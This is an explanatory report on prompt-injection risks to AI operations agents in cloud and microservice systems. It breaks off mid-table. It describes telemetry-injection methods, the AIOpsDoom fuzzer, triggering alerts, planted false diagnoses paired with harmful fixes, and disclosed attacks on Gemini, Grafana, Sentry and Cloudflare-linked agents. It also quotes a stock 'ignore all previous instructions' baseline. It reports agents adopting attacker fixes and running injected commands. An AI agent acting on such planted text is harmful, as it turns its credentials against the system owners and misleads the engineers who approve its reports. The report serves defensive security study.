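# Security Risks of AI Agents for IT Operations in Cloud and Microservice Systems

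## What operations agents do and what they can reach

Operations agents are programs that use a large language model to help run other computer systems. They read the records a cloud application keeps about itself, work out why something has broken, and propose or carry out a repair. They are part of AIOps, the use of AI for IT operations. Vendors often sell them as SRE agents, after site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping large services running. As of December 2026, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and several makers of monitoring software offer them.

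Operations agents pose a security risk because they read text that strangers can influence and also hold credentials that can restart, reconfigure or downgrade production, the live systems that customers use. Strangers can influence the text because a public web application records much of what its visitors send it. Older tools tended to have only one of these properties. Log viewers display untrusted text without being able to change anything, and deployment tools, which can change nearly everything, do not act on error messages. An agent can do both, so text that a visitor gets into a log can lead it to change production.

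### A shop made of small services

An online shop might be built as microservices, which are many small services that call one another over a network. One service shows the web pages, and others handle the catalogue, shopping carts, checkout and payments. The checkout team can release new code without touching the catalogue. But a single click may pass through five services, so a fault in the payment service can look to a customer like a slow web page.

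Applications like this usually run on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across a group of machines and keeps them running. Engineers give Kubernetes a written description of what should run, such as three copies of the checkout service at version 42, each with a set amount of memory. Kubernetes keeps adjusting the machines to match the description, and if one copy crashes it starts another. To repair the shop, an engineer mostly edits that description, for example to return to version 41 or run six copies instead of three, or asks for a restart. Anyone with the right credential can do each of these with one short command, so the blast radius of an operations credential, meaning everything one wrong or hostile action can affect, may be the entire shop.

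Engineers learn what the shop is doing from its telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sort telemetry into logs, metrics and traces in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, which they describe as the first security analysis of AIOps. Logs are text records of single events, such as a refused payment. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or requests per second. A trace follows one request through every service it touched and shows how long each step took. Observability tools collect and store this data for searching, and raise an alert when a rule or an anomaly detector fires. Common open-source examples are Prometheus for metrics, Loki for logs and Jaeger for traces.

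Some of the text in logs comes from customers. If a visitor to an online lamp shop asks for a product that does not exist, the catalogue service may well log the error along with what the visitor typed. Outsiders can exploit this to make a system record text of their choosing, which Pasquini and colleagues call telemetry injection.

### One incident from alert to repair

Suppose a shop's checkout team releases version 42 and the checkout slows until it misses its response-time target. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), uses almost the same incident as its running example.

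An alert usually starts the agent, but a ticket, a chat message or a schedule can too. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an alarm in the monitoring service starts AWS's agent. The alarm sends a notification, which starts a small program that signs the alarm data with a secret and posts it to the agent's web address. The signature proves that the alarm came through the right pipeline, but not why it fired. An outsider can set off an alarm by sending enough broken requests.

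The model then writes a query, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose the next query. For the lamp shop, a sensible sequence would be recent releases, the response-time graph, a few of the slowest traces, and the errors that the checkout service has logged since the afternoon. Bilal and colleagues want these queries to be few and "discriminating", so that each answer rules out some rival explanation. This part of the work, called root cause analysis, traces an incident back to the fault that caused it. Pasquini and colleagues note that many agents also have a general command line, which gives them access to far more than the telemetry store.

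Once the evidence seems sufficient, the agent submits a diagnosis and a remediation, a change meant to end the incident. Here it might report that version 42 opens a new database connection for every order and recommend that the shop go back to version 41. The submission goes to an engineer, or to another agent that applies it. In the survey's version, any such change must first pass policy checks. It then goes to a small share of the traffic, which is called a canary release, with triggers that undo it if things get worse.

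Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent describes an incident that begins with an alarm about high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory is at 94% and has been climbing for two hours, that there were no recent releases, and, from its stored record of past incidents, that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, a person approves, memory falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. But a restart clears memory whatever filled it, so the drop is hardly any evidence about the cause. An agent that checks its work this way can close an incident on a wrong diagnosis.

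### Levels of autonomy

Agents differ a great deal in how much of this cycle they complete without a person. Bilal and colleagues arrange the possibilities as a ladder and define each rung *k* by a short formula:

*A*ₖ = (read tools, write tools, gates)

An agent's autonomy consists of what it may look at, what it may change, and which checks its changes cannot bypass. These checks, called gates, are outside the model and can be a person's approval, an automatic policy rule, or a test that a change preserves some essential property, such as the checkout's ability to reach the payment service. Because this definition does not include the language model, switching to a more capable model leaves the agent's autonomy level the same, while removing the approval step raises it even if the agent's code is unchanged.

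The lowest level is a read-only assistant that searches and summarises. At higher levels, agents suggest hypotheses and manual steps to an engineer, and above that they draft the change and run checks on it. The highest level is a closed-loop controller that continuously submits changes and verifies the results. The survey also separates the authority to propose from the authority to execute, so an agent may write the rollback to version 41 without being able to apply it.

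Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records and conclude that safeguards do not keep pace with agents' authority. The evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete for configuration changes and closed-loop operation. A survey of published work cannot count vendors' private testing, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, vendors spent 2026 adding features in the areas with the least public evidence.

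### What the products of 2026 may do

Azure SRE Agent has the widest documented reach. It has been generally available since March 2026, according to Reimling (2026) in *Hitzefrei for On-Call*. Microsoft states that the agent can run any operation in Azure's command-line tool that its identity permits, but that it rejects deletions and all commands to Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. The identity is an account that Azure creates for the agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the customer chooses between a Reader level, which covers diagnosis, and a Privileged level, which adds rights to modify the kinds of resources in the groups that the customer selects.

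A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before acting. In Review mode it proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it; in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and Review is the default for the agent as a whole. In its mid-2026 documentation, however, the default for a new incident response plan is Autonomous. A new agent with Reader rights can do little harm this way, but once a team grants it Privileged rights, a response plan left on its default can restart production services without asking.

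The approval step, with its Approve and Deny buttons, applies only to operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further controls, the agent sends emails, posts to Teams channels and queries external data sources based on its own reasoning and the plan's instructions. In the survey's terms, email is a write tool with no gate, and it may be more useful than the infrastructure operations to an attacker who wants to get data out of the system.

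When Azure SRE Agent's own identity lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs for one operation. Microsoft calls this the on-behalf-of flow, and it lets a Reader-level agent use an administrator's rights after a single approval. Teams can also split work among sub-agents, each in Review or Autonomous mode, but all of them share one identity (msandbu, 2026, *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*). Separate run modes therefore do not give them separate permissions. Since November 18, 2026, the agent has also had built-in connectors for AWS and Google Cloud in public preview (Microsoft, *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud*). Connections to Google Cloud start with read access, and Microsoft says that switching one to write does not by itself grant new permissions on Google's side.

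AWS moved more slowly towards write access. Its DevOps Agent became generally available on March 31, 2026, and was renamed AWS Ops Agent at the re:Invent conference, a change that MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* calls the product's next evolution. Until August, the agent could read widely, but the only changes it could make were opening tickets and support cases. AWS's security documentation from that period listed this limit first among its safeguards against malicious instructions in the agent's data. AWS's *Document history* shows that on August 25 the company documented "directed actions", operations that the agent performs on a customer's systems at an operator's request. By December 2, it also lists multi-stage mitigation plans that an operator can run one stage at a time, stop, or roll back.

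Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature days after its release. The customer first gives the agent a role, and AWS's ready-made policy for it allows almost every action on every resource, except those that manage identities and accounts. AWS describes the role as an upper limit on the agent's permissions. An operator must approve each action, and the agent then receives temporary credentials limited to that operation on those resources. AWS also limits the agent to a list of supported operations, and refuses deletions and several ways of widening permissions even if the operator approves them.

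Takayama deleted a firewall rule in front of a database. The agent found the cause but could not restore the rule, because that operation was not on the list of allowed operations. In another trial, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

These per-action credentials limit what a deceived agent can do after an approval, but they don't help the approver judge whether the diagnosis is true. If the lamp shop's engineer approves a harmful rollback because the explanation looked reasonable, AWS will issue the credentials that the rollback needs.

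The permissions of Google's assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, depend on who starts the work. A request typed into the chat panel runs with the user's own permissions, and Google Cloud requires the user's explicit consent for any action that changes state. Background tasks use a separate account made for the agent. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*, investigations that start from an alert, in private preview since April 2026, make no changes to the customer's environment. Google's marketing is bolder, with Bachman and Envid (2026) describing in *Gemini Cloud Assist* the automation of infrastructure operations through the Google Cloud and Kubernetes command-line tools and Terraform, a widely used program that builds infrastructure from written descriptions. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Google database agent executes repairs once engineers approve them.

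Observability vendors build agents on the telemetry they already hold. Help Net Security's *Dynatrace Intelligence automates incident triage and remediation with AI agents* (2026) describes one Dynatrace agent that starts by itself when a new problem is detected and another that coordinates repairs with the agents of AWS, Azure and Google. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* covers a public preview in which New Relic's Autopilot exchanges logs, traces and permission data with the AWS agent. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Itiel Shwartz, a co-founder of the Kubernetes company Komodor, estimates that its product resolves about 30% of cases alone and only informs a person. The links between products matter more for security, because a misleading log line that one agent accepts can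 reach another company's agent as part of a finished diagnosis.

### Turning an agent's authority against its owner

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone who controls part of a model's input replaces the model's intended task with another. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model will read later, such as a web page, a database entry or a log, instead of prompting the model directly. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A false error report that suggests a "fix" may work better than an explicit command, because the agent's job is to act on error reports.

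This is dangerous in operations because of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority to do something that person isn't allowed to do. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write in a protected system directory. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the billing records file in that directory as the output file. The compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it never checked on whose behalf it was writing. The agent in the lamp shop is in the same position as the compiler. A visitor cannot downgrade the shop's database, but if the visitor's text persuades the agent that a downgrade will fix the problem, the agent can do it and will pass every permission check.

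Attackers can reach an operations agent from several positions, which differ in what the attacker must already have:

- An outside user has only the public website. Pasquini and colleagues assume no more than this, with no inside knowledge and no idea which model or agent the target runs. Their attack requires that the target uses AIOps, has a public interface, and records something from that interface in its telemetry.
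- An author of tickets or documents can write into the places where the agent looks for context, such as a support queue or a runbook, the written instructions for handling a known kind of incident. This may be an employee, a contractor or a customer with a support account.
- A tool supplier provides an external tool that the agent calls. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for external tools and data, and AWS cautions that custom MCP tools may lack the security controls of its own.
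- The holder of another cloud account is a customer of the same provider in an unrelated organisation. Vendors run these agents as shared services, so this attacker looks for gaps in the separation between one customer's agent and everyone else.

AWS tells customers to make sure that connected data sources contain trusted data, and to limit access to trusted users wherever outside systems supply data to the agent. A company can do this for its ticket queue, but a public online shop cannot do it for its logs, because strangers produce most of the traffic and the agent's job includes reading the errors their requests cause.

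### The AIOpsLab test bed

Researchers can't try such attacks on a real shop and publish the results, so they use test systems. AIOpsLab, an open-source benchmark from Microsoft Research and university partners, is the most important one for attacks on operations agents. It sets up a live microservice application on Kubernetes, generates user traffic, injects a fault, and lets an agent investigate. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), who present a rival benchmark in *SREGym*, explain that AIOpsLab scores four tasks separately for each failure: detecting it, finding the faulty service, identifying the root cause, and repairing it.

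Three of its applications recur in security experiments. SocialNet is a small social network where users write posts and read timelines. HotelReservation lets users search for hotels and book rooms. Both come from DeathStarBench, an academic collection of microservice applications. AstronomyShop is an online shop like the lamp shop, but it sells telescopes and similar goods. It is the demonstration application of the OpenTelemetry project, which maintains an open standard for telemetry.

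Clark and colleagues criticise AIOpsLab because its faults are mostly in the application layer, whereas real faults also come from operating systems and hardware. They add that it mostly injects one failure into an otherwise clean system, and that it grades diagnoses by exact label matching, so it can mark a correct answer as wrong. Their own benchmark has 90 problems, with harder faults and background noise. Agents using models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the failures and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%, depending on the pairing of agent and model. Newer models probably do better, but nobody was trying to deceive the agents in these tests.

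AIOpsLab's clean environment also affects security results. In a quiet system with a single fault, an agent sees few clues besides a planted error message. In production, the message would sit among thousands of unrelated warnings. The agent might overlook it there, or might find it harder to notice that it does not fit. Attack success rates from AIOpsLab, the shares of trials in which the agent proposes or performs the attacker's intended action, therefore do not transfer directly to a busy production system, where the rates could be higher or lower.

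## How outsiders get text into telemetry

Visitors to a web application cannot open its log files, change the code that writes them, or alter stored entries, but some of what they send when they load pages, fill in forms or call its public interface may end up in its records. Pasquini and colleagues therefore consider telemetry harder to reach than the web pages and documents in most research on indirect prompt injection, where the attacker usually controls everything the model will read. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that analyse security logs, emphasises how easy the route is, since applications log traffic by design, whoever sends it. The two views are compatible because almost anyone can get something into a log, but an attacker needs a particular sentence to arrive legibly in a place where the agent will look.

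### Why error records contain what users typed

Engineers collect telemetry to diagnose problems, so applications tend to record failures in more detail than successes. The lamp shop's catalogue service logs what the visitor asked for so that engineers can tell a mistyped address from a missing catalogue entry. Logs of failed logins usually include the user name, and logs of missing pages may include the requested address and the User-Agent, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, a benchmark of attacks on agents that read cloud logs, points out that programs typically put the offending input inside the error message. Any user whose input causes an error can therefore write to the log without any permissions in the cloud account.

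Pasquini and colleagues give two conditions for an injection. The request must cause the system to create a telemetry record, and at least one field of that record must contain text that the sender chose. Many requests meet only one condition. A refused payment may add one to a counter, which can't hold text. A product review may contain several paragraphs of the sender's text, but it isn't telemetry if the shop only stores it in a database. Senders only partly control some fields. For example, an attacker can choose which IP address a request comes from but can't put a sentence in that field.

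Web requests are the most accessible source of such text, but there are others. Shah lists the output of malicious software packages, responses from outside services, and contributions to a company's build system, whose output agents also read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of stored files. It describes a system that places bait resources in a cloud account and has a language model investigate whoever touches them. An intruder who can write to the bait chooses the file names, which appear word for word in the records. An intruder who suspects a trap has an obvious incentive to choose names that read like instructions to an automated analyst.

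### Log injection and telemetry injection

Attackers were tampering with logs long before language models read them. In classic log injection, an attacker sends input that an application writes to its logs without cleaning it, and the input usually breaks the log's format. Many log files hold one event per line. If an application copies a user name into such a file without removing line breaks, an attacker can submit a name that contains a line break followed by a fake entry. The file then shows an event that never happened. Other versions cut an entry short or insert control characters. Attackers usually do this to hide an intrusion or mislead investigators.

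In 2026, Elastic disclosed a flaw of this kind in Kibana, its web interface for searching and charting logs. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49091* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, Kibana wrote specially crafted input to its log files without neutralising it. If someone opened a file in a terminal that interprets control sequences, the input could change what the terminal displayed. Elastic's *Kibana 7.17.15, 8.11.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-53)* (2026) rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Because the attack depends on control characters that logs do not need, customers who cannot upgrade can follow Elastic's advice to view the files only in tools that ignore such sequences, and can check for attacks by searching the logs for unexpected ones.

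An attacker can carry out telemetry injection without unusual characters, by putting a plain sentence where the application expects a user name or a product number. The application then writes a normal entry around it, with the correct timestamp, severity and order of fields. Removing line breaks leaves the sentence intact, and structured formats such as JSON, which store each value under a label, accept it as a valid value. Pasquini and colleagues write that defences which enforce log formats or sanitise input in the traditional way are ineffective against their attack. A length limit on logged user names might stop the simplest cases, but it would be harder to apply to web addresses and User-Agent lines, which are often long for legitimate reasons.

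Pasquini and colleagues chose the broader name because the same method applies to traces and metrics as well as logs. Earlier researchers had also manipulated telemetry to steer automated network defenders trained by reinforcement learning, but in those studies the attacker had already broken into the system and could change its signals directly.

Some attackers combine the two techniques. In one example from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a single web request carried both an attack and the text that concealed it. The attack was an obvious SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into an application's input. The address field held the concealing text, which was a forged marker for the end of the logs, a classic trick, followed by a verdict that the event was harmless. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, summarised the entry as routine traffic and classified it as benign.

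### One failed request, from the browser to the agent

Pasquini and colleagues give a complete example using SocialNet, the small social network in the AIOpsLab test bed. When a user follows someone, the browser sends the web server a request containing that person's name. The attacker sends the same request but replaces the name with a sentence or two of false diagnosis. In the example, the attacker blames the site's missing-page errors on an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source the attacker chose.

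SocialNet finds no user with that name, so the follow fails. A script on the web server writes an error entry with the time, the severity, the script and line that failed, the sender's IP address, the request, and a message that the user is not registered. The message names the missing user, so it contains the attacker's text in full. Both conditions are now met, and the entry has the same layout as one for a mistyped name.

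The agent reaches this entry on its fifth step. It first asks which metrics are available, then reads the figures for network transmission errors, dropped packets and memory use, which are numbers and cannot contain injected text. It then requests the web server's logs, and the log tool returns the tainted entry. The output does not mark any part of the message as written by an outsider, although a careful reader might notice that the user name contains advice on server maintenance.

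A request for a page that doesn't exist can carry more copies of the text. In another SocialNet entry, the attacker's text appeared in the path of the file the server tried to open, in the record of the request, and in the Referer header, which normally names the page the visitor came from.

### How AIOpsDoom finds usable fields

An outsider doesn't know which actions leave a record or which fields the record will contain. AIOpsDoom, an open-source tool by Pasquini and colleagues, searches for these actions and fields and automates the attack. Its main parts are a crawler and a fuzzer.

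The crawler records the requests that a browser sends during a session on the target site. It discards images and other static files, removes duplicates, and keeps the forms, searches and API calls that accept input. The fuzzer (a program that sends malformed input to see what breaks) then repeats those requests with the attacker's text in the parts a visitor can change, including parameters, cookies and headers, but leaves critical values such as login tokens unchanged. It also adds unrequested fields and requests pages that do not exist, sometimes with the text in the address, because an application may record only the address of a failed request.

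By default the fuzzer changes one field at a time, so a form with ten fields produces ten requests. It sends them in random order because agents often read only the most recent telemetry, and shuffling gives each kind of request a better chance of being among the last. The version in the paper doesn't adapt to the target's responses, but Pasquini and colleagues say that their community edition does and needs fewer requests.

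In one run against SocialNet, the tool sent 120 requests and produced 29 tainted records. The researchers counted these afterwards with full access to the system, which a real attacker would not have. They also calculated an average hit rate for each application across their main attack experiments, dividing the number of hits by the number of requests sent:

| Application | Average hit rate | What the attacker could taint |
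|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 75.32% | Logs from several services, often more than one entry per request |
| HotelReservation | 21.75% | Only traces, and only the addresses of requests |
| AstronomyShop | 5.50% | A small share of a large and varied body of telemetry |

To calculate these rates, Pasquini and colleagues count every tainted entry as a hit, because they often cannot tell which request produced it. A request that leaves three entries therefore counts three times, and the rate can in principle exceed 100%. Multiple entries are common in SocialNet, where a failed attempt to follow someone can produce both a warning from the service that looks up users and an error from the web server. The 75.32% rate therefore does not mean that three in four requests succeeded. The run with 29 records from 120 requests has a rate of about 24%, far below the average, and the paper does not explain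 the gap. The averages are better evidence of how the three applications compare than of what a single run will produce.

The applications differ mainly because their developers chose to record different things. HotelReservation gives an attacker the least opportunity. Only its traces can carry an outsider's text, and they record only the address of each request, so text in a header or form field never reaches the telemetry. Web addresses also distort the text by replacing spaces and many punctuation marks with codes. AstronomyShop's low rate is harder to explain. Pasquini and colleagues say only that the applications generate telemetry by different logic. The fuzzer's method probably contributes, because it tests fields separately and counts every field that the shop never logs as a miss.

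A low hit rate doesn't make an application safe. The attack succeeded more often overall against AstronomyShop than against HotelReservation, even though the hit rate was about a quarter as high, because the text that did get through was more readable. AstronomyShop does have some protection that the hit rate doesn't measure, because it monitors a large amount of data that outsiders cannot influence, and an agent that spends its time on that data may never open a tainted record. Defenders can also run the fuzzer on their own applications to list the fields that outsiders can write to.

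### Setting the agent to work

Tainted telemetry has no effect until an agent reads it. An alert, a person or a schedule can start an operations agent, and an outsider can either cause one of these or wait for one to happen.

In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues set an alert to fire when an application returned more than 100 HTTP errors with status code 404 (page not found) or 500 (server error) within 60 seconds. An attacker could trigger it from any laptop, since it takes fewer than two failed requests per second for a minute. The fuzzer already generates such errors, so at a high enough rate it plants the text and triggers the alert in the same pass. The researchers say the exact threshold matters little as long as it is realistic. Alerts on repeated password resets or failed logins would give an attacker similar openings.

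The attacker benefits from raising an alarm here, because the alarm brings in the agent they want to deceive. Someone scanning a company's systems normally tries to avoid alarms, which bring in defenders. The attacker also influences what the agent investigates. If the alert reports a surge of missing pages, text that offers a reason for missing pages will look relevant. The test applications had no real faults, so the attacker caused the entire surge that the agent investigated.

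Some agents start only when they receive a ticket or chat message. An attacker who can file tickets could report that a page has stopped loading, and so control when the investigation begins and where it starts. Without that access, the attacker has to plant text in the telemetry and wait for a staff member to start the agent for another reason.

An attacker doesn't need to trigger an agent that runs on a schedule, but it helps to leave visible problems, such as many errors, for the agent to find. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with the agent that had best resisted their other attacks, which combined GPT-4.1 with Flash, a framework that supervises the agent's steps. The agent received no alert, only the task of looking for anomalies, and still adopted the planted fix in 11 of 15 runs. But new entries push older ones out of the portion of the log that an agent reads, so an attacker who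 doesn't know the schedule may have to keep sending requests.

### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

The attack has also worked on a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. The security company Tenable reported the flaw to Google in December 2024 and published it in March 2025. Its advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (TRA-2025-10), credits the discovery to Liv Matan and rates the risk as medium. Gemini Cloud Assist could summarise log entries for its users, and Tenable noticed that it read the raw entries to do so.

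Tenable set up a victim program on Cloud Functions, Google's service for running small pieces of code on demand, and sent it a web request with instructions for Gemini in the User-Agent header. Google's logging service stored the header with the rest of the request. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a longer account of this flaw and two others in Gemini, explains that the text began with characters that close a field and a record, so that the model would read what followed as an instruction instead of as part of the log entry.

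When the mock victim asked Gemini about the entry, the summary it gave in Google's own console included the attacker's message with a phishing link. The console showed only a shortened version of the prompt, so the victim would have had to click "Additional prompt details" to see the injected text.

The victim first had to get Gemini to read the entry, either by pressing the "Explain this log entry" button or by asking any question that sent Gemini to the logs. Tenable's examples include asking which cloud function ran last, or why an application works for some users but not for others. People on call ordinarily ask such questions, so an attacker could wait for one. The victim then had to follow the link and enter a password, as the mock victim does in Tenable's video.

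Tenable demonstrated only the phishing, but it suggested a worse attack in which the planted text would tell Gemini to look up a customer's publicly exposed resources or misconfigured permissions and put the findings in a link. Tenable wrote that this should be possible because Gemini had permission to query the resource inventory, but it reported no test. Because the attacker needed no account with the victim, Tenable warned that someone could send the same header in bulk to public services across Google Cloud. It listed ten products that might be exposed, including virtual machines, load balancers and storage.

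Google confirmed the finding on January 2, 2025, and told Tenable on March 5 that it had fixed the flaw, about eleven weeks after the report. Log summaries no longer display clickable links, so web addresses appear as plain text. This makes the phishing attack much harder but changes only the assistant's output. Visitors can still put any text in a User-Agent header, Google's services can still log it, and the assistant still has to read logs to explain them. The logged text could therefore still lead the assistant to give a false explanation of an incident, since that doesn't require a link.

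### Disclosures in 2026

Security researchers have since reported the same route into other monitoring products, with varying amounts of evidence. In April 2026 Noma Security disclosed GrafanaGhost, an attack on Grafana, a widely used dashboard for metrics and logs. As CyberScoop describes it, the attacker sends a request with a specially written web address, Grafana records the address in its entry logs, and Grafana's AI features process the instructions hidden in it. The attacker's goal is to move private data to a server outside the company, with no login and no click from a user. Grafana Labs disputes this. Its chief information security officer, Joe McManus, told SecurityWeek that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed out that they were malicious. He said the company had quickly patched the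 one issue the research revealed. In his account, the instructions can still get into the logs.

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from applications. Websites send it errors directly from their visitors' browsers, so the key that allows this, called a DSN, has to be in the page's public code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that anyone who copies the key can submit a complete error report. The attacker doesn't have to make the application fail or find out which fields it logs.

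Tenet sent error reports to Sentry with a false "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own advice and contained a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the command with the developer's privileges. These agents ran on developers' machines, but an operations agent that reads Sentry would receive the same report. Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations, which is an estimate of how many an attacker could reach, not how many have been attacked.

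The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the weakness on June 3, 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that catches a single string. An attacker can avoid such a filter by changing the wording.

In August 2026 Tenet presented a related attack, GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference. SC Media reports that it worked against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a request that they expect the company's web application firewall to block, with a User-Agent header written to resemble a finding from a security scanner. Cloudflare logs the block along with the header. Later, someone asks an agent to review the errors and fix them, and the agent makes harmful changes to "resolve" the finding. Tenet's demonstration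 used Cursor, a coding tool, with permission to read Cloudflare's data and change Cloudflare settings through MCP. The firewall keeps the request from reaching the application, but the log entry still delivers the attacker's text to the agent.

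## Why agents accept a planted diagnosis

Text planted in a log does harm only if an agent believes it, and language models have become fairly good at refusing text that tells them to abandon their task. Pasquini and colleagues avoid this refusal with text that appears to help the agent do its task. They plant a false explanation of the incident and a fix that weakens the system, and the agent submits both as its own answer. They call this technique adversarial reward-hacking.

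### A false cause joined to a harmful fix

The planted text consists of what Pasquini and colleagues call the lead, a false cause that fits the visible symptoms, and the body, a remediation that would make sense if the lead were true. In the SocialNet attack, the lead was the outdated web server and the body was the upgrade from the attacker's software source. Upgrading is a normal fix for outdated software, but the lead would not have justified creating a new administrator account.

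An attacker who causes the symptoms can also choose an explanation to match them. Someone could send the lamp shop a few hundred broken requests for product pages, blame the errors on an incompatible database version, and recommend downgrading to an old release with a known security hole. The errors are real and appear on the shop's graphs. If the attacker stops sending the requests once the shop has downgraded its database, the error rate falls, and an agent that checks its work by watching the error rate will record a successful repair.

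A false diagnosis is more convincing when it names the software the site actually runs. Attackers can often identify a site's web server and its version with free scanning tools, without any access to the system.

The name comes from reward hacking in machine learning, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work its designers wanted. In the adversarial version, an attacker plants the shortcut. The comparison is loose, because nobody scores an operations agent during an incident, and the experiments don't show what happens inside a model when it accepts the text. One could equally say that the agent looks for an explanation and stops when it finds one already written. Pasquini and colleagues cite a related earlier attack, in which Zhang, Yu and Yang used pop-up windows to trick agents that operate a computer through its screen into clicking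 where the attacker wanted.

### No instruction to disobey

Ordinary prompt injection gives the model a new task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The user only asked for an inbox summary, so the planted action conflicts with the request, and developers train models to notice such conflicts.

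A planted diagnosis involves no such conflict, because the engineer asked for a cause and a fix and the agent delivers both. To reject the diagnosis, the agent would have to test whether it is true or check why a user name contains advice on server maintenance.

Pasquini and colleagues tried to measure the difference by replacing their text with ten standard injection prompts collected online. One told the model to ignore all previous instructions, another was written as if by a developer debugging the system, and several wrapped the request in a novel or a game. They followed each prompt with the same harmful fix as before. They tested the prompts where their own attack had worked best, on SocialNet with GPT-4o and a simple agent framework, and switched off the external safety filters so that only the model could refuse. They ran each prompt three times, and none of the runs succeeded.

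In 53.6% of the runs, the agent identified the text as the work of a bot or an attacker and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually the surge of errors that the fuzzer caused. In the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. These percentages fit 28 runs (15, 12 and 1). Ten prompts tried three times each would make 30 runs, and the paper does not account for the other two.

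The comparison favours the new attack somewhat. The baseline prompts about novels and tabletop games come from attempts to make chatbots misbehave, and they look out of place in a web server's error log. The baseline texts also lacked a false cause, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding a suspicious order from that of leaving out the explanation. Cruder text also works on some models. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a forged verdict fooled GPT-4o-mini.

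Disguise seems to matter less outside IT operations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition by strategy. Explicit orders to break the rules succeeded in 3.4% of about 50,000 attempts, and instructions hidden in legitimate-looking content succeeded in 3.4% of about 103,000. A typical target in that competition had some other job, such as answering an email, whereas an operations agent is already looking for a repair when it finds the planted one. That may be why disguise helps so much more in IT operations, but no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

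### True details around a false claim

In the SocialNet example, the agent's report repeated the attacker's planted diagnosis, that the web server was too old to support the site's current encryption settings, and the attacker's fix. It also correctly gave the server's exact distribution and version number, which the attacker had not supplied.

Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add facts from the system to the false cause, so that the report reads like the result of an investigation. Anyone who reviews the report also loses the best clue that something is wrong, which is that the advice sits where a user name should be in the raw log. In the report, the advice appears in the agent's own words, beside a version number that the reviewer can confirm.

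A reviewer with time to think might still object that a web server normally has to complete the encrypted connection before it can answer "page not found", so an encryption mismatch is an odd cause for that error. The researchers did not show the reports to on-call engineers, so it is unknown whether they would notice. They also did not count how often the added details appeared. They expect the details to help a false diagnosis get past human and automated reviewers. That is a reasonable guess, and it matters for every product that relies on a person to approve changes.

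### The AIOpsDoom evaluation

To test the attack more widely, Pasquini and colleagues varied the application, the agent framework, the language model and the attacker's goal. They used all three AIOpsLab applications. One agent used ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The other used Flash, which supervises the workflow and lets the agent learn from earlier failures. Each ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three changes:

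- adding a malicious package repository, from which the system would then install the attacker's code;
- downgrading a service to a version with published security holes;
- weakening a configuration setting, for example by moving health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

This gives 36 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 3). The researchers ran each one five times, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the application on new virtual machines before every run. The agent had at most 35 steps to read telemetry, run shell commands and submit a solution. If it submitted nothing, the researchers counted the attack as a failure.

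The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent's remediation matched the one the attacker intended. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged this by comparing the two. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the judgement is easy because the agent either recommends the attacker's repository or doesn't.

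The attack succeeded in 90% of the trials.

| What varied | Setting | Trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 60 | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 60 | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 60 | 82% |
| Agent framework | ReAct | 90 | 91% |
| | Flash | 90 | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 90 | 96% |
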